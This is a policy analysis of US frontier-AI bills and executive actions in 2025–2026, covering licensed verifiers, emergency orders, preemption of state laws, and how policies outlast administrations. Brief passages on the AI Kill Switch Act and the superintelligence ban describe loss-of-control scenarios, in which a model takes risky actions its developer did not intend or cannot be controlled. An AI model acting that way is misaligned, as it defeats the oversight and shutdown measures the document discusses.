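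The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose it estimates a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a model with $5 billion in expected benefits would pass. At a one-in-100 chance, the expected loss is $10 billion and the same model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities to within a factor of ten, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

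Under the July version of the bill, a developer that rejected the recommended fixes would not automatically break the law. Commerce could require another assessment, and a verifier that saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. But it had no clear remedy for a serious weakness that was not yet an emergency. Trahan's November revision adds corrective orders, which could provide one.

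Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no private market for verification exists yet, so the government should do the work first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers. The bill instead delays the largest developers' duty to hire a verifier until a year after Commerce licenses the first verifier able to take a client. The duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a license. If Commerce took the full 180 days to write its rules and licensed a verifier the next day, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment.

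A developer would also choose its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license if verified models prove unsafe. But it also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. That protection may be necessary to attract verifiers, since a single disaster could bankrupt a small firm, but it makes government supervision of them much more important.

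### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.

A provisional order would expire after 45 days at the latest. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it relied on and show that the evidence supported the order. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding.

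Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Willful violators could also face up to 10 years in prison.

The bill would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had in June. An order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground.

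That clause would be an improvement, but a future secretary could avoid it by citing the risk of foreign military use, as Lutnick did in June, and arguing that the order had nothing to do with a catastrophe. Congress could prevent this by making the clause cover any federal order that withdraws a model on safety or security grounds.

Court review is the weakest part. A developer could challenge only a final order, in the federal district court in Washington. If a developer requested a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary took the full 30 days to decide, no judge could normally consider the order for at least 40 days. The courts might never review a provisional order that expired without a final one, which could happen with an order as short as the one against Anthropic.

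The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself, or the secretary's authority, is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a company that accepts the power as valid but argues that the secretary used it as punishment. The omission is serious because a federal court found in August that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic.

The secretary would also have a lot of discretion over the technical evidence. A final order would require a technical assessment only if the secretary had published methods for making one, so the secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any methods. The secretary would have to consult the department's new AI security official but could ignore the advice. Allowing a court to review a provisional order within days would do more to prevent abuse than additional procedures inside Commerce.

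An order would cover modified versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

### From the June draft to the November revision

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards. The draft set a $500 million annual revenue threshold for its duties on large developers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill's lower revenue test could therefore cover companies that spend heavily but have little revenue.

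The draft's three-year freeze on state laws drew the most criticism. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the freeze could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it harmful overall because of its preemption. Other critics complained that the draft would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

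In July the sponsors narrowed the preemption to public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports, but gave it no end date. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the bill displaces state law only where it creates federal duties, and identifies its targets as the same three state laws.

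The preemption also went further than that explanation suggests, because the ban on state incident-reporting rules covered developers of any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covered only frontier developers. A company that trained a biology model with 10^24 operations would have had no duty under the bill to report a dangerous incident, and no state could have passed an AI law requiring it to. The bill also set no delay for preemption but gave large developers a year to publish their frameworks, so California's requirements could have lapsed months before the federal ones began.

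*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the sponsors also dropped some useful parts of the June draft, including its protections for whistleblowers. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the government but would have no new protection if their employer found out and fired them. Restoring those protections would have little downside and would help officials learn of incidents that a company had decided not to report.

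The June draft would have established CAISI in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July bill relies instead on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, objects that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions, although the official would have to write several major sets of rules. The bill's only funding is fees that cover the cost of registration. With a budget like CAISI's $10 million, the office would struggle to license verifiers and read every report.

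Reactions to the July bill were better. Americans for Responsible Innovation titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, supported the bill after criticizing the draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Trahan said such criticism had made the bill stronger and that Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

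On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update adds corrective orders and lets states keep laws stronger than the federal one. Letting states keep stronger laws meets the main objection from safety groups, but it also removes much of what developers would gain from a federal law, because California could again go beyond the national standard.

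### Other proposals in Congress

The other proposals differ mainly in when the government could stop a model and which officials would decide.

| Proposal | Stage | Federal power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in September 2025 | Developers could not release an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; revised in November | Commerce could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk |
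| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control |
| Senate negotiations | No text by mid-September 2026 | The government could block the release of some unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Permanent ban |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline in November 2026 | The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger |

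The SAFE AI Act is closest to the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released its outline on the same day as Trahan's update. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, also wants to leave room for the states, which puts her at odds with the White House. The two House proposals are now similar enough that their sponsors could merge them.

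The AI Kill Switch Act deals with a narrower problem. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Homeland Security officials could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", described as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the power as limited to certain emergencies.

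A shutdown order would be easy to carry out for closed models, as Fable's quick withdrawal showed, but impossible for downloaded copies of open ones. It also helps only if someone notices the problem in time, so incident reporting and monitoring would probably do more good than the ability to shut a model down.

The Kill Switch Act could also clash with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which bars other federal powers over imminent catastrophic risks unless they expressly refer to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both without changes, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no authority in the most dangerous cases.

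A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, usually understood as AI far more capable than people, and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the bill would also criminalize today's AI, because it outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits.

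The case for a ban depends on whether people could control such a system. If they could not, audits and shutdown orders would come too late, and only stopping its development would be reliable protection. But a US ban would not bind developers in China, and a broad definition could outlaw useful systems that pose no such danger. Supporters would need an international agreement and a test that distinguishes a precursor to such a system from an ordinary improvement.

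Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

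### Could Congress require approval before release?

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the Energy Department would test models, including by trying to find their weaknesses, and could examine their training data and weights.

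A statute would settle whether Congress has given officials the power to act, which was in doubt for both Biden's reporting rule and the order against Anthropic. Congress can regulate products sold across state lines, which clearly include AI models, but the Constitution sets harder limits.

The most serious legal objection concerns free speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked basic safeguards, including requirements that the censor prove its case and that a judge decide quickly. If releasing a model counts as speech, an approval system would need similar protections, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would be vulnerable because they can last 45 days without ordinary court review. The government would likely reply that it was regulating what a model does, not what it expresses. That argument is stronger for a closed model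 sold as a service than for published weights.

Congress would also have to say what "safe enough" means. The Supreme Court allows agencies to fill in details if a law gives them a guiding principle, and in 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company did calculations under federal supervision. Courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's use of verifiers on similar reasoning, because the verifiers only advise the officials who make the decisions. But since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a company could ask a court to decide for itself what "imminent" means.

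The lack of an accepted safety test may be a larger obstacle to requiring approval of frontier models than the legal obstacles. The Food and Drug Administration can require clinical trials because researchers broadly agree on how to run them. Without a comparable test for frontier models, an approval requirement could give officials nearly unlimited discretion or become a formality. Congress could start by requiring tests for a few measurable dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let officials delay a release only if the model fails.

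### After the 2026 midterms

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thune will no longer set the Senate's agenda, and Cruz will stop chairing the committee that handles most AI legislation.

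A law that blocks state rules and puts little in their place is now much less likely. Republicans failed to pass one in 2025, when they controlled Congress and the White House. They have a reason to try again before January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats can wait until then.

Investigations of the executive branch are much more likely. Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials about the order against Anthropic and the unpublished framework for reviewing models. They can do this without Trump's agreement, so hearings may bring results sooner than legislation.

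Bills like the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act have a better chance of becoming law than before, since both have Republican sponsors and would leave stronger state laws in place. But Trump can veto them, and the national standard he called for in December 2025 would replace state laws rather than set a minimum that states could exceed.

The obvious compromise is for Congress to preempt some state law in exchange for serious federal duties. Democrats have less reason to accept a weak version of that deal than they did in June, because state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. Each new state law also gives developers more reason to want a deal. Klaassen and colleagues expect the patchwork of state rules to continue but think the election could produce a federal standard.

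Neither required approval nor a permanent ban on superintelligence is likely to become law while Trump can veto it. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress. Another serious incident could quickly change the odds of passage, since two of these bills were introduced only a few days after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

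## How rules are undone or kept when the administration changes

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a later president could not cancel it alone. Most federal actions on frontier models between 2023 and 2026 were much easier to undo, and how easy depended on their legal form.

### Five ways to remove an inherited policy

| Procedure | What it removes | Time needed | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
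| Revocation by the president | Executive orders and memoranda | One signature | Almost nobody, unless the revocation itself breaks a law |
| Letting a proposal lapse | Rules that are not yet final | None | Someone who can show that Congress required the rule |
| Announcing non-enforcement | The threat of penalties, but not the rule | A day | Rarely anyone, since courts seldom review decisions not to enforce |
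| Formal repeal | Final rules | Often a year or more; days for export controls | Anyone the repeal harms, except that export controls are largely immune |
| Disapproval by Congress | Recent final rules | Weeks or months | Hardly anyone, since the law bars court review |

Final rules are the hardest for a new administration to remove. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), an agency generally has to repeal a rule through the same process it used to make the rule. It publishes a proposal, considers public comments, publishes the final repeal and usually waits at least 30 days before the repeal takes effect. Febrizio, of George Washington University's center on regulation, notes that this often takes years. Guidance is easier to remove because agencies can usually withdraw it without asking for comments.

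An agency must also defend its change of policy in court. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency has to give good reasons, address earlier findings that contradict the new policy, and consider people who relied on the old rule. It can't avoid these requirements by postponing the rule indefinitely, because courts generally treat a delay as an amendment to the rule.

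The usual procedures for repealing a rule did not bind BIS, because Congress exempted export controls from them. BIS could have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in a day, but it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and left the text in place for 18 months. Officials were most likely still arguing about a replacement. In the meantime, exporters had only the announcement to rely on. The government usually has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory have pursued sales made during those months, although the announcement would have given companies a good defense.

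The Congressional Review Act gave Congress a quicker option. It lets both houses cancel a recent rule by simple majority if the president signs the resolution. A new Congress can also cancel rules issued in the last months of the previous administration. Trump signed more than a dozen such resolutions against Obama-era rules in his first term.

Congress could have used the Congressional Review Act to overturn the AI Diffusion Rule until about May 2025. But a disapproval would also have barred BIS from issuing a rule that was "substantially the same", and the administration had reason to avoid that because it was promising a replacement. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but they could not use the act against Trump's rules without his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

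The administration can drop an informal request without any procedure, because there is no rule to repeal or challenge. It had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release. It dropped that request in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a British newspaper. Companies and allies cannot plan around policy that changes this easily. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the US approach volatile and argues that it undercuts AI safety worldwide.

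### What the revocation of Biden's order ended

Executive Order 14110 lasted just under 15 months. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, as one of 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled together, according to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Rescinds 78 Executive Orders and Presidential Memorandums*. Three things ended at once:

- the presidential instruction behind the mandatory reports on training runs and computing clusters;
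- the instruction to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models;
- the few agency deadlines that had not yet passed.

Part of the order had relied on emergency powers, so Trump also had to notify Congress. He did so eight weeks later in a letter printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025).

By the time President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI executive order, agencies had done much of the work it required, including the NTIA's study of open-weight models. The Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals apart from a few 2025 deadlines, according to *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein.

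Other work survived because it had a separate legal basis. Biden's order had not created the AI Safety Institute, and the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were between those companies and NIST. The budget office's memoranda on agencies' own use of AI stayed in effect until April 2025. Wiley Rein notes that Trump initially left in place Biden's January 2025 orders on data centers and cybersecurity. A pilot program that gives university researchers access to computing power also continued, and Trump's AI Action Plan supported it.

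The revocation therefore removed the order's main duty on frontier developers but left most of the government's capacity to test models.

### The record at three dates

The first column describes the position just before Trump took office.

| Instrument | January 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order on scrutiny of frontier models | In force | Dropped | Revived, with voluntary access |
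| Mandatory reports on training runs and clusters | In force | Dropped | Dropped |
| Testing agreements with developers | In force, with two developers | In force, under a renamed institute | Changed: five developers, new terms |
| Chip controls on China | In force | Changed: H20 sales licensed, H200 sales announced | Changed: case-by-case review up to the H200 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights | Issued, with compliance due in May | Dropped in practice | Dropped formally |
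| Checks on foreigners who rent US chips | Proposed | Still only proposed | Revived as the remote-access rule |
| National security memorandum on AI | In force | In force | Changed: NSPM-11 replaced it |
| Budget office rules on agencies' AI | In force | Changed | In force as changed |
| Order on building data centers | In force | Changed: Trump's own order replaced it | In force as changed |
| Federal campaign against state AI laws | None | New order in force | In force, but behind schedule |

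Both revived policies took a different legal form. Voluntary access replaced demands under the Defense Production Act, and export licenses replaced the customer checks that Biden had proposed under emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in the order Trump had revoked.

### Why an administration opposed to oversight took it up

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that countries would win the future "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety". In May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that the White House was preparing to vet new models before release.

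New hacking abilities explain most of this change. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* names Anthropic's Mythos as the cause, and the timing fits, since officials began planning a review within weeks of learning what it could do. There was also evidence of real attacks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries than a year earlier. Google had just reported its first case of an attacker exploiting an unpublished software flaw with an AI-developed technique.

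The June order's narrow focus on hacking also suggests that officials had not adopted Biden's general view of AI risk. If they had, they would probably have included biological weapons and loss of human control, as he did.

The balance of influence inside the White House better explains why Trump refused to sign the order on May 21 but signed it on June 2. New capabilities can't explain the change, because the models were the same on both dates. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work on AI, and his ally Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, then the chief of staff, was receptive.

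According to TechCentral.ie, Defense Secretary Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, wanted tighter restrictions to keep such models from China, while Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. The June order took the voluntary approach, and Sacks still had enough influence to get the review period shortened.

The two explanations overlap, because the new capabilities probably caused some of the shift in influence. Wiles had not usually been involved in AI policy, but Bessent's concern about a particular model drew her in. She is no longer chief of staff, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, and her departure offers a partial test of the two explanations. If her successors let the review lapse while models keep improving, personnel will look more important than it does now.

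Some observers attribute the change to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the priority had apparently become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". Some evidence supports this. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), although the order was voluntary. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive told Lutnick the export controls would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

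However, the quarrel is a poor explanation for the policy as a whole, because the government wanted early access to everyone's models. In the spring, while officials were planning the review, the White House was also drafting guidance to help agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's new models. On May 6, Wiles wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)). That was only a public statement, but the later limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are consistent with it.

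Public opinion made the change easier. On May 18, more than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, Axios reported. In a poll cited by Fortune (2026), 87% favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. But Trump pulled the draft order three days after the letter, so this pressure was not decisive.

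### What made some policies last

A statutory basis did little by itself to keep a policy in place. Trump abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule but kept much of the chip controls on China, though both rested on the same 2018 law. The reporting requirement also had a statutory basis, and it lasted about a year. The testing agreements did not depend on a statutory duty, yet they survived and expanded to three more developers.

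This happened because Congress had allowed officials to do these things but had not required them to. But California's frontier law imposes its duties directly, and it still binds developers despite the federal campaign against state AI laws. Laws with an end date are less secure. The Senate, for example, gave the 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law only a short extension.

Presenting a policy as a national security measure did more to help it survive. Lutnick kept the AI Safety Institute's testing and recast it as security work. But BIS had justified the reporting requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule on national security grounds, and Trump dropped them. He also relaxed the chip controls despite strong security objections from Congress. A security argument protects a policy only if the new officials see the same threat and think the policy addresses it well.

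Industry consent fits the record somewhat better. Developers had agreed to the tests, but Nvidia and Microsoft opposed the AI Diffusion Rule. The main counterexample is the chip controls on China, which have survived four years of opposition from Nvidia, though in a weaker form.

Companies also change their positions on regulation. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by late June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised measures worse than anything Biden had proposed. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that some in the industry wanted Biden-style regulation back. They might not have supported such rules in practice, but stable rules look more attractive to a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product in an afternoon.

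A policy's usefulness to the new administration may matter more than any of these factors. Chip controls gave Trump leverage in negotiations with Beijing. The testing agreements let his administration examine new models without a fight with the companies. The reporting requirement offered information that his advisers didn't yet want, under an order he had promised to cancel. Dropping it turned out to be shortsighted, because reports on planned training runs could have given officials earlier warning of the models that alarmed them in 2026.

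This pattern is easy to fit after the fact because it comes from ten policies and one change of party. It still suggests that Trump's own measures are fragile. The next president can revoke the June order with a signature in January 2029, and the September accord can end without anyone signing anything.

The next president could also keep the system and make it stricter. The framework for reviewing models is secret, so officials could change its terms without publishing anything. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned in May 2026 that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. The risk is real, though "inevitably" is too strong. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose export controls on Anthropic's models, and Lutnick's successor will inherit it.
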